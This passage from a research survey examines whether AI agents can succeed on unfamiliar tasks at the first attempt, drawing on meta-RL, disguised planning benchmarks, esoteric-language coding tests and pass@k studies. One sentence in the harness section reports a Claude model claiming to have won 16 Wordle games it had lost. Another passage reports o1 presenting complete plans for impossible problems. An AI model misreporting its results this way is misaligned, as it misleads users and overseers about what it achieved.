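The team then tested AdA, with fixed weights, on 1,000 tasks whose games had not appeared in training. On more than 80% of the tasks, AdA's score on its last attempt rose as it was given more attempts. The biggest gain came between one attempt and two, but the score kept rising up to 13 attempts, more than twice as many as AdA had ever had in training.

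To compare AdA with people, the team built 30 tasks by hand and recruited 100 players, who first learned the controls on 23 practice tasks. AdA improved with repeated attempts about as quickly as the players did. Some players had trouble with lag, so the comparison is more reliable for the rate of improvement than for absolute scores. Results differed on a few tasks. People could work out that they had to push two fragile objects together with a third, which AdA never managed. AdA solved another task that required handling objects more precisely than people could.

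With only one attempt, AdA scored about the same as a comparison agent trained only on single attempts, so training on repeated attempts had neither helped nor hurt its first attempt. Its first-attempt score was the same whether it had one attempt in total or eight, although it could see how many remained. The team thought this consistency might be the best policy for these tasks, or might be a flaw in the training, which rewarded every attempt and so discouraged sacrificing the first.

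AdA may still have adapted during a first attempt. In one task with hidden rules, it used its early attempts to try different pairs of objects until it found the right one or hit a dead end. The comparison agent had also trained on a huge range of tasks, so it may have learned to do the same within its single attempt. But exploring within an attempt can't help in some tasks. In one, the goal object is behind one of two distant doors, and the agent only has time to reach one of them. As with the slot machines, it has to guess on the first attempt but can use the result on the second.

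AdA is old and small by current standards, but it is still useful evidence because the researchers generated every task themselves and could check that the test games were new.

### Learning from records of learning

Prediction alone can also produce a network that explores, if it has the right data. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, first ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm separately on each of many tasks and saved everything it did, from its early blunders to its eventual mastery. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history up to that point. It minimised

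$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(a^{(n)}_t\mid h^{(n)}_{t-1},\,o^{(n)}_t\big)$$

where $n$ numbers the tasks, $a_t$ is the recorded action, $h_{t-1}$ the history before it and $o_t$ what the learner could observe at that moment.

One of their tasks was a dark room, a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The learner wanders early in a record, then heads more and more directly for the goal after some rewards. To predict the learner's actions well, the transformer has to predict wandering when the history contains no reward, and slightly better actions than the recent ones once there are rewards. If the transformer then acts on its own predictions, each attempt becomes the history for a slightly better one.

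The researchers tested this explanation by training the same network only on records of experts. In most settings, it failed to explore or learn, because experts go straight to the goal and never show how to look for it. The network also learned a near-optimal strategy only when the history was long enough to cover two to four attempts. These results are still far from first-attempt competence, since the tests in the dark rooms ran for 1,000 attempts and the new tasks differed from the old ones only in where things were hidden.

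In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) instead trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to predict the best action in a situation, given a set of past interactions with the same task. The slot machines show how this can lead to exploration. Before any pull, the left machine is the better choice in half of the training cases, so the network gives it a probability of 50%. After one win on the left, it is the better choice in 90% of the training cases with that record. An agent that picks actions with these probabilities will still try the right machine one time in ten, and less often as evidence accumulates. Statisticians call this rule Thompson sampling. Lee and colleagues found that their network explored when it could gather new data and acted conservatively when it had only a fixed record, although they had not explicitly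 trained it to do either.

Both methods need data that may be scarce in ordinary text. A repair manual gives the procedure that works and omits what its writer tried first, so it resembles the expert records that failed in Laskin and colleagues' test. A language model should learn something about exploring from the many debugging threads and failed recipes on the internet, but perhaps much less than it learns about finished solutions.

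### Teaching language models to explore

Early tests fit this suspicion. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that language models did not explore robustly without substantial interventions. Researchers then began training models to explore. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) introduced Paprika, a method that samples a model's own runs on varied tasks and trains it to favour some over others. Its success on new tasks was uneven. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a success rate of 2% on Mastermind, a code-breaking game.

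Jiang and colleagues applied the RL² recipe more directly, to a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a short reflection on what went wrong and can read it during the next attempt. If the second attempt succeeds, the actions of the first attempt also receive 60% of the reward. For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on the same number of attempts with four ordinary reinforcement learning methods. The table compares their approach with the strongest of these four, showing the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt and within three attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes, and Webshop is a simulated shopping site.

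| Task | Ordinary training: first attempt | Ordinary training: within three | Trained to adapt: first attempt | Trained to adapt: within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Given two more attempts at the Minesweeper boards it had failed, the model trained to adapt solved about 54% of them, while the ordinary model solved 6% of the boards it had failed. Ordinary training had made the model's behaviour more uniform, so a second attempt tended to repeat the first. But the ordinary model did better on the first attempt at both Minesweeper and Webshop. This is the same trade-off as with the eleventh slot machine, although here nobody can tell how much of the lower first score came from deliberate exploration and how much from weaker play.

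These were new instances of familiar games. Jiang and colleagues also trained on four kinds of household chore in a text simulation and tested on two others, which still took place in the same simulated homes. Success rose from 58.1% with ordinary training to 81.0% on chores that involved cooling an object, and from 36.0% to 50.2% on chores with two objects.

Lin and colleagues tested models on tasks that differed more from the training tasks. They trained the models on five games (rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack), rewarding the number of successes in three attempts, and tested them on Mastermind and on finding a way through an unknown maze. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on its third attempt at the maze 55% of the time, compared with 45% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games and 22% before either kind of training.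 On Mastermind the figures were 59%, 21% and 27%, so ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the success rate on the third attempt.

The maze is the more convincing of the two tests. Mastermind closely resembles Wordle, since in both the player infers a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Each Mastermind attempt also allowed only three guesses, so three attempts at the same code amount to one game of nine guesses. Larger models gained most on the third attempt and only modestly on the first, where the 14-billion-parameter model could do worse than smaller ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that larger models may use the first attempt to gather information.

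Their 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2, a much stronger general model from OpenAI. This may suggest that a little of the right training makes up for a great deal of scale. It also shows that training on repeated attempts at small games isn't the only way to reach that level, since GPT-5.2 got there by some other route. Today's leading models are stronger still, and experiments on models with 4 to 14 billion parameters can't show how much the leading models would gain from such training.

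Another approach has agents explore an environment before attempting the task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested this in simulated homes, science experiments and crafting games. It found weaknesses in how existing models explored, but training them to explore made this phase consistently useful. An agent that can explore safely beforehand may therefore do well on its first real attempt without having practised the task.

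Work on virtual worlds has also moved to pretrained models. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents a generalist agent for such worlds, built by a team that includes several people who worked on AdA. AdA started from random weights and was trained only in XLand, whereas SIMA 2 builds on Google's Gemini model and so starts with broad knowledge. In practice the two views can be combined, with pretraining supplying the knowledge and further training teaching the agent to investigate.

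### What adaptation depends on

An agent can only correct itself if it gets feedback on its mistakes. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's input, its performance on the slot machines fell to chance. Delayed or ambiguous feedback causes smaller problems. One of AdA's hand-built tasks required a chain of seven rules with no reward until the end, which looks easy to people but is hard for an agent that learns from reward. In another, a black sphere destroyed the goal object as soon as the two were in sight of each other, and even people found it hard to notice what was happening.

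Mistakes also have to be recoverable. AdA could recover from a dead end because the world reset within 40 seconds. In one task, the agent started with the goal already met and was receiving reward, but any object it looked at would vanish. An agent that doesn't know this rule will probably look around, which ruins the attempt but teaches it what to do on the next one. That lesson would be useless if the agent had only one attempt, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem that Plaut and colleagues describe. Training can teach some caution, which helps when a new danger resembles the old ones. The DeepMind team included dead ends partly so that AdA would not trigger every rule it came across.

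Whether learning to adapt helps on a first attempt therefore depends largely on what the agent can undo. Attempts at a maze count as separate only because the maze resets between them, whereas a software agent can rewrite a failing script several times within its first attempt at the user's task. In work like this, the gains that Jiang and Lin and their colleagues measured on second and third attempts could improve first attempts. Those gains would not help with an action that the agent can take only once.

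Finally, the new task has to resemble the training tasks at some level. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs of machines where one machine's odds revealed the other's made the network worse on pairs where they did not, because it had learned to rely on that pattern. AdA had trouble using one object to push another for a similar reason, since XLand tasks rarely required tools. It still failed after the DeepMind team showed it a successful human demonstration of that task, so it lacked more than information about the solution.

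Variety in training widens the range of tasks a model can adapt to. AdA did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with 200 million, and the larger of two networks gained more from the bigger pool. When all training took place in one empty room, increasing the network's size beyond a certain point lowered its scores. But these results come from tests within XLand, and even Jiang and colleagues claim only that their method carries over to harder tasks of the same kind or to fairly similar ones. Newer benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 test more directly whether this ability to adapt extends to games with unfamiliar rules and no instructions.

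Sometimes researchers give up on quick adaptation and go back to practice. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied symbolic and spatial tasks unlike anything in a language model's training text. They concluded that mastering these tasks takes extensive trial and error, which requires too much computation for a large model, so they had very small networks do the exploring. With this help, a 3-billion-parameter language model scored 0.86 on average, against 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. The method is an efficient way to learn a new task, but the small networks practised on the test tasks themselves, and training to adapt was supposed to make such practice unnecessary.

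## The view that competence reaches only as far as training and experience

Sceptics think a model trained on most of the internet seems generally capable only because few tasks are unlike anything in its data. In their view, it can't do the tasks that are, just as a tourist who relies on a phrasebook can order meals and buy train tickets but can't say anything that isn't in the book.

### Four arguments

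Researchers have given different arguments for versions of this view, and any one of the arguments could be right even if the others are wrong.

François Chollet separates skill from intelligence because a developer can buy almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Without its weighting terms, the definition is roughly

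$$I\approx\operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\theta_T\cdot\frac{GD_T}{P_T+E_T}\right]$$

$T$ is a task in the range, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill the system reaches, $GD_T$ is how far the task goes beyond the system's training for it, $P_T$ is the relevant knowledge the system started with, and $E_T$ is the relevant experience it received. If two systems become equally good at a task that goes equally far beyond their training, but one drew on ten times as much knowledge and experience, that system counts as one tenth as intelligent on that task.

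In Chollet's formula, more pretraining raises skill, but it also raises experience, which is in the denominator, so a good first attempt by a model trained on trillions of words earns little credit. The definition doesn't predict that the attempt will fail. Someone who needs a working program may not care how much data the model was trained on. Chollet's point matters to them mainly if their next task falls outside that data.

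Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, has made the narrower argument that language models produce something close to the plans in their training text without checking that the plans work. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) call this "approximate retrieval" in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. A plan works only if each action is possible when its turn comes, and checking this means working out what all the earlier actions have changed. Without that check, a retrieved plan for moving house might sound sensible but have the van leave before the piano is loaded.

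In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues argued that a network trained to predict text will be more accurate when the right answer is a probable sequence of words, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. One of their tests used a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was probable and 13% when it was improbable, although the decoding procedure is the same for both.

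In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating human writing can't take an AI system far beyond human knowledge, because that writing contains only what people already know. They think AI can go further, but that agents will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

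Kambhampati's and McCoy's arguments are the easiest to test. If both are right, accuracy should fall sharply when researchers keep the logic of a problem but remove its familiar wording.

### Blocksworld in disguise

Kambhampati's group built a test of this kind into *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning problems for language models. Many of the problems come from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different names for every action and fact. For example, picking up a block from the table becomes "attacking" an object. The solver can attack an object only if it is a "province" (in the original, a block with nothing on top of it) and a "planet" (a block on the table), and there is "harmony" (the hand is empty).

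Valmeekam and colleagues print a solved example. It has four objects, a to d. At the start, b "craves" c, which means that block B is on top of block C, and the goal is for c to crave b. Four actions are enough:

| Step | Disguised action | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feast b from c | Lift B off C |
| 2 | Succumb b | Put B on the table |
| 3 | Attack c | Pick up C from the table |
| 4 | Overcome c from b | Put C on top of B |

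A person can solve the plain version in a few seconds by picturing two blocks swapping places. In the disguised version, the solver has to notice that c can't be attacked at the start because it isn't a province. Feasting b from c makes c a province but ends the harmony that an attack also needs, and succumbing b restores that harmony. Both versions are equally easy for an ordinary planning program, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names. One such program, Fast Downward, solved every problem in the test set in a fraction of a second.

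The language models of 2024 performed roughly as Kambhampati's argument predicts. The best of them, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of 600 plain problems with three to five blocks, but no model reached 5% on the disguised ones. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguise back into blocks. With the key, it solved 10% of the disguised problems, compared with around a third of the plain ones. A model that could both translate and plan should have done about as well on the two versions.

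Then OpenAI released an early version of o1, trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. PlanBench had been public for two years, so o1's training data might have included the disguise. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore made a new one from random strings of letters and digits. The score fell to 37.3%, but earlier models had solved none of these problems. Valmeekam and colleagues called o1 an "approximate reasoner", so Kambhampati's group had already stopped applying the retrieval argument to models of this kind.

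In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the group still found large gaps (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024). o1 solved 94% of package-delivery problems written in plain words, but 52% when the names were random. It solved only 24% of 110 plain Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. The researchers also added a contradictory goal to 100 plain problems to make them impossible. The model recognised 27% of these as impossible and gave a complete plan for 54%. When the impossible problems were disguised with random strings, it recognised 16% and gave a plan for 79%. This is worrying for first attempts, because an agent would carry out such a plan with no sign that anything was wrong.

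### Newer models on disguised problems

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test with 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning problem. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

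| Solver | Plain tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

On tasks where every name was meaningless, Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the most recent international planning competition. It is hard to see how a system that only retrieved plans could do this.

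The model saw through the disguise for four of the eight kinds of task. Its written reasoning shows, for example, that it recognised a puzzle about pushing boxes from the structure of the rules. But recognition does not seem to explain its success, because the disguise should then have reduced the number of tasks it solved much more on the other four kinds. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 on the kinds it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the rest.

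The names still mattered, though. Every model that could solve plain tasks solved fewer disguised ones, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words). This is roughly what we would expect from McCoy and colleagues' argument, although the effect on accuracy is now small for the best model.

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested the effect of names in a more controlled way. They replaced the names in 40 Blocksworld problems a quarter at a time, leaving the problems otherwise unchanged. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without o1's kind of training, solved 67.5% with the original names, 62.5% with a quarter replaced, 47.5% with half, 37.5% with three quarters and 40% with all. It never declined to answer, but with replaced names it more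 often wrote actions that were malformed or impossible at that point. With only 40 problems, the individual steps are uncertain, but the overall fall is probably real.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% for Gemini 3 Flash on Mystery Blocksworld, so at least one language model now does well on a test that every language model once failed. The paper reports only 33% for GPT-5.4, but the disguised names can't be the main reason, because GPT-5.4 scored even lower, at 21%, on one set of problems with ordinary names. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% over the same four problem sets on which GPT-5.4 averaged about 28%. A setting such as the time allowed for reasoning could explain GPT-5.4's low scores better than a lack of ability. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because another language model judged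 the plans, and its repeated judgements of the same GPT-5.4 plans differed by six percentage points.

### Five obscure programming languages

Programming allows a similar test, because almost any program that can be written in a common language can also be written in one that hardly anyone uses. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked models to solve 80 short programming problems in five deliberately strange languages. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list.

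- **Brainfuck** has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their contents.
- **Befunge-98** programs are grids of characters that the computer can read in four directions.
- **Whitespace** ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- **Unlambda** has functions but no variables.
- **Shakespeare** programs are plays in which the dialogue does the calculations.

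GitHub, the main public site for code, has about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. Models have therefore had far less Brainfuck and Shakespeare code to learn from, and their developers have little commercial reason to train them for these two languages.

Sharma and Chopra tested GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5, each in five conditions. In the simplest, the model received the language's documentation and the problem, and wrote the program in one attempt. In another, it also received three solved examples. The other three conditions allowed up to five rounds of correction. One used the output and error messages from running the program, another used a written critique by a second copy of the model, and the third used separate planning and criticising steps. A program counted only if it passed all six of its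 tests.

In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini solved all 80 problems, while Qwen and Kimi missed one in each language. In the obscure languages, no model in any condition solved more than 11.2%, and every success was among the 20 easiest problems. These are the percentages for GPT-5.4, which had the highest score:

| Language | Documentation only | Three examples | Program output | Critique | Planner and critic |
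|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| Whitespace | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlambda | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shakespeare | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Across all the models, the three examples added an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Showing the models the program's output helped a little more, but adding a critic didn't help further, probably because the critic also lacked knowledge of the language. Allowing eight independent tries at each problem barely helped.

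GPT-5.4's Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs often ran but did the wrong thing, while between 70% and 100% of its programs in the other three languages broke the rules of the language and could not run. The prompt included those rules, but that was evidently not enough for the model to follow them reliably.

An early abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concluded that examples in a prompt mostly activate what a model already knows rather than teach it anything new. An older study, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, fits this idea. Models in it wrote some correct code after receiving documentation and a few examples. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in that study raised accuracy in Pyth, a language derived from Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples seem to help more when they connect a new language to a familiar one.

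### The same languages with tools

In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra published a follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, which gave the same problems to coding agents. The agents could save files and run any number of programs before submitting an answer. The researchers left out Unlambda because its programs ran too slowly. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in the other four languages, including all the Whitespace problems, none of which it had solved before.

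The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate code in Brainfuck, an obscure language, instead of writing the code by hand. This method is called metaprogramming. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to add two numbers in Brainfuck, its handwritten program of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated about 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed every test. Python let the agent name memory cells and reuse working pieces, while in raw Brainfuck one misplaced symbol can break everything after it.

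When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 of the 80 problems to 29, and Opus's fell from 64 to 27. The drop supports the sceptical view that the agents' competence was in Python, and that they succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But nobody had told them to do this, and people handle new tasks in much the same way. Even with the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 6% in the earlier study's best condition, so much of the improvement must have come from being able to run and revise programs freely.

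Written advice on metaprogramming hardly helped the weaker agents. When the researchers supplied working Python code for building generators, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. More chances to run code also mainly helped the agents that were already making progress.

This spread between agents is some of the best evidence for Chollet's distinction. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of repairing Python projects, Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% and Opus 79.6%. On the obscure languages, Kimi averaged 11.3% and Opus 86.9%. Two models can be about equally good at familiar work but differ greatly in how well they learn something unfamiliar, so anyone who looked only at the SWE-bench scores would badly misjudge one of them.

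Whether the agents succeeded on a first attempt also depends on what counts as one. They had three submissions for each problem and worked through all 80 in one session, so the language was no longer new to them by the later problems. However, Opus solved all of the first 20 problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98, so it didn't need much practice. The same GPT-5.4 failed almost every time when it had to write the whole answer before testing any of it, so the earlier figures are a better guide to tasks with that constraint.

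Sharma and colleagues also can't be sure how new the languages were to the strongest models, whose training data is secret. All of these languages have public documentation and some public programs, and the problems are standard exercises.

### People and harnesses

A common reply to the sceptics is that people also struggle when a problem is put in unfamiliar terms, and on some well-known puzzles they do. In one devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. Only about one in ten chooses correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when it is about the legal drinking age. Familiar wording evidently helps people to reason, so a drop in a model's score when a problem is reworded doesn't prove that the model was merely retrieving an answer.

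The comparison with people on the planning tests is incomplete. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 39 of 50 people (78%) solved a plain Blocksworld problem after seeing one example, a rate well below o1's score on similar problems. A fair comparison on the disguised version would need people to try it too, preferably with pencil and paper, since a model can write out its reasoning up to a limit.

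A low score may also be partly due to the harness. Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025), in *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks*, had an early Claude agent play Wordle in a web browser. It solved 17 of 63 puzzles. Among other problems, it misread the colours of the letters and failed to delete invalid words before typing new ones. When they instead gave a chat version of Claude a clear picture of the board and more detailed instructions, it solved 34. Even then, it claimed to have won 16 games that it had lost.

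A harness can do the planning as well as tidy up the input. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5.4 translate each problem into a formal description and pass it to a planning program, which raised its score on Mystery Blocksworld from 33% to 100%. For someone who wants a valid plan, this method fully answers Kambhampati's criticism, and his group has long recommended it. The result doesn't show that the model can plan, because the program did the planning. The method also requires the model to describe the problem correctly and someone to have already written a program that solves problems of that type.

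### Which arguments hold up

Kambhampati's claim was right about the models of 2024 but is wrong about the best models since. Corrêa and colleagues used new tasks, meaningless names, no tools and automatic checking, and their result is close to one that sceptics should have agreed in advance would refute the claim. The concern about guarantees remains. A planning program's answer is certain to be valid, while a model may present a flawed plan as valid, as o1 did for impossible problems. Researchers could settle this for current models by repeating the test with new impossible problems in disguise. If a model rejected nearly all of them and hardly ever rejected a solvable one, little of Kambhampati's case would remain.

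McCoy and colleagues' argument still holds in a weaker form. Unfamiliar wording now lowers the best model's accuracy by a few percent and makes it reason much longer, whereas earlier models lost nearly all their accuracy. The argument would fail if a model did equally well on likely and unlikely versions of a task with the same amount of reasoning. Until then, the extra reasoning matters most when an agent has little time to think before it acts.

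No experiment can refute Chollet's definition, since it is a proposal about how to use the word "intelligence". But experiments can test the related claim that today's models owe their success to the amount of their training and not to efficient learning. That claim would be doubtful if a model trained on a modest, fully known dataset learned new kinds of task about as quickly as people do. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come closer to such a test than planning puzzles or obscure languages do, because the player has to discover the rules. However, the leading models are trained on large datasets that are not public, so even a high score would not fully refute the claim.

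Silver and Sutton's argument is the hardest to judge. The coding agents needed the results of their own actions to succeed, which fits the general idea that competence depends on experience. But they used those results within a single session and their weights never changed, whereas Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with experience as a source of training. A model trained only on human text, with no reinforcement learning, would refute their argument if it made discoveries like those in OpenAI's October papers. Today's results can't decide the question because the models behind them have usually been trained with both human text and reinforcement learning.

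## What reinforcement adds to a pretrained model

Today's leading models have had both pretraining and a lot of reinforcement learning, so a good first attempt doesn't show which stage produced the skill. People who think broad pretraining is enough would credit pretraining and say that reinforcement mostly gets a model to use abilities it already has. Those who think models must be trained to adapt would credit reinforcement on other tasks, where a model may have learned general habits such as testing a program before submitting it. Sceptics would suspect that the model had practised the task or one very like it.

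These explanations lead to different predictions. If the skill came from pretraining, a model without reinforcement should occasionally succeed at the task. If it came from reinforcement on other tasks, the reinforced model should be able to do unpractised tasks that the pretrained model can't do in any reasonable number of tries. If it came from practice on the task itself, most of the improvement should disappear when the task changes.

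### One success in many tries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets the same question twice will usually give two different answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 5% of tries has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries, because the chance that all 100 fail is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The model can solve the problem, but someone who acts on its first answer will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

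In practice, researchers collect $n$ answers to a problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. For example, if 2 of 10 answers are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is about 53%.

Pass@k can also go down while first answers get better. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, so its average score is 5% with one try and 99% with 100. After training, it solves six of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other four, so its average is 54% with one try and 60% with 100. Most users would much prefer the trained model, even though it can no longer solve four of the problems.

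### Models before and after reinforcement

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on math problems from school arithmetic to olympiad questions. They allowed up to 1,024 tries per problem. They also tested programming and questions about diagrams, but the starting models for those tests had already had some training to follow instructions.

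The reinforced models did better on the first try, often by a wide margin. With tens or hundreds of tries, the original models caught up and usually moved ahead. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries.

In tests of mathematics and programming, the original models also solved nearly every problem that the reinforced models solved. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the original 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 at least once. The reinforced version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the reinforced model solved 20, including only one that the original model had not solved.

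A model could also reach the right number by luck, especially over hundreds of tries. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. Of 25 arithmetic problems that the original model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one correct answer reached by sound reasoning. A program is less likely to be correct by luck, since it has to pass every test, and the results on programming problems were similar.

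Part of the improvement on first tries may come from learning to lay out answers properly, which would raise the score without adding any mathematical skill. Yue and colleagues gave the original models no worked examples, and without them these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

### Practised and unpractised problems

Another experiment by Yue and colleagues bears on whether practice carries over to new problems. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and held out 821 from the same collection for testing. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved on one try and within 256 tries as training went on.

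| Training steps | Practised problems: one try | Practised problems: 256 tries | New problems: one try | New problems: 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 training steps, the model improved almost as much on new problems as on the ones it was practising, so it was learning something general. Over the next 300 steps, it gained another 16 points on the practised problems but only 3 on the new ones, so most of what it learned then was specific to the practised problems. During those 300 steps, its score when allowed 256 tries per problem kept falling.

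One small experiment therefore gives some support to all three explanations. The original model could already solve about two thirds of the problems given enough tries, which supports the pretraining explanation. Practice on other problems nearly tripled its first-try score on new ones, and practice on the problems themselves raised the score a good deal further.

The evidence for the narrowing is weaker than the evidence for the improvement. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement algorithms, and the trained models' scores on new problems within 256 tries ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, slightly below to slightly above the original model's 69.1%.

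On MATH500, an easier set of mathematics problems that the researchers had kept out of this training, the first-try score rose from 34.5% to 76.3%. But these problems are fairly similar to the mathematics problems used in training, and results on less similar tasks are mixed. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, ordinary reinforcement on five games helped a model in an unfamiliar maze but made it worse at Mastermind. Neither experiment can show how much practice in mathematics and coding would help with a task such as running a meeting or repairing a pump.

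### Why reinforcement favours what a model already does

Trainers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, a paper on robots, set out the standard result for the best policy under such a penalty. For a problem where each answer is simply right or wrong, it becomes

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

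Here $y$ is an answer, $r(y)$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 100, a success rate of 5% becomes 84%, while a rate of one in a million becomes only one in 10,000. An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward.

Rare solutions are even harder to learn in real training, because a batch without a success contains nothing to reinforce, and Yue and colleagues' runs used only eight answers per problem.

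The formula can't explain why some problems became harder, since it never lowers the odds of a right answer. Yue and colleagues had also removed the penalty from their runs, so the formula describes those runs only roughly. One likely cause is that reinforcement makes a model's answers more alike. When the researchers increased the randomness of a reinforced model's answers to match the original's, its scores over many tries improved slightly but stayed below the original's, so lost variety accounts for only part of the difference.

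Imitating a stronger model did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, did better than the original Qwen model no matter how many tries both were given. A small model can evidently learn new skills after pretraining if the training data contains examples of them.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

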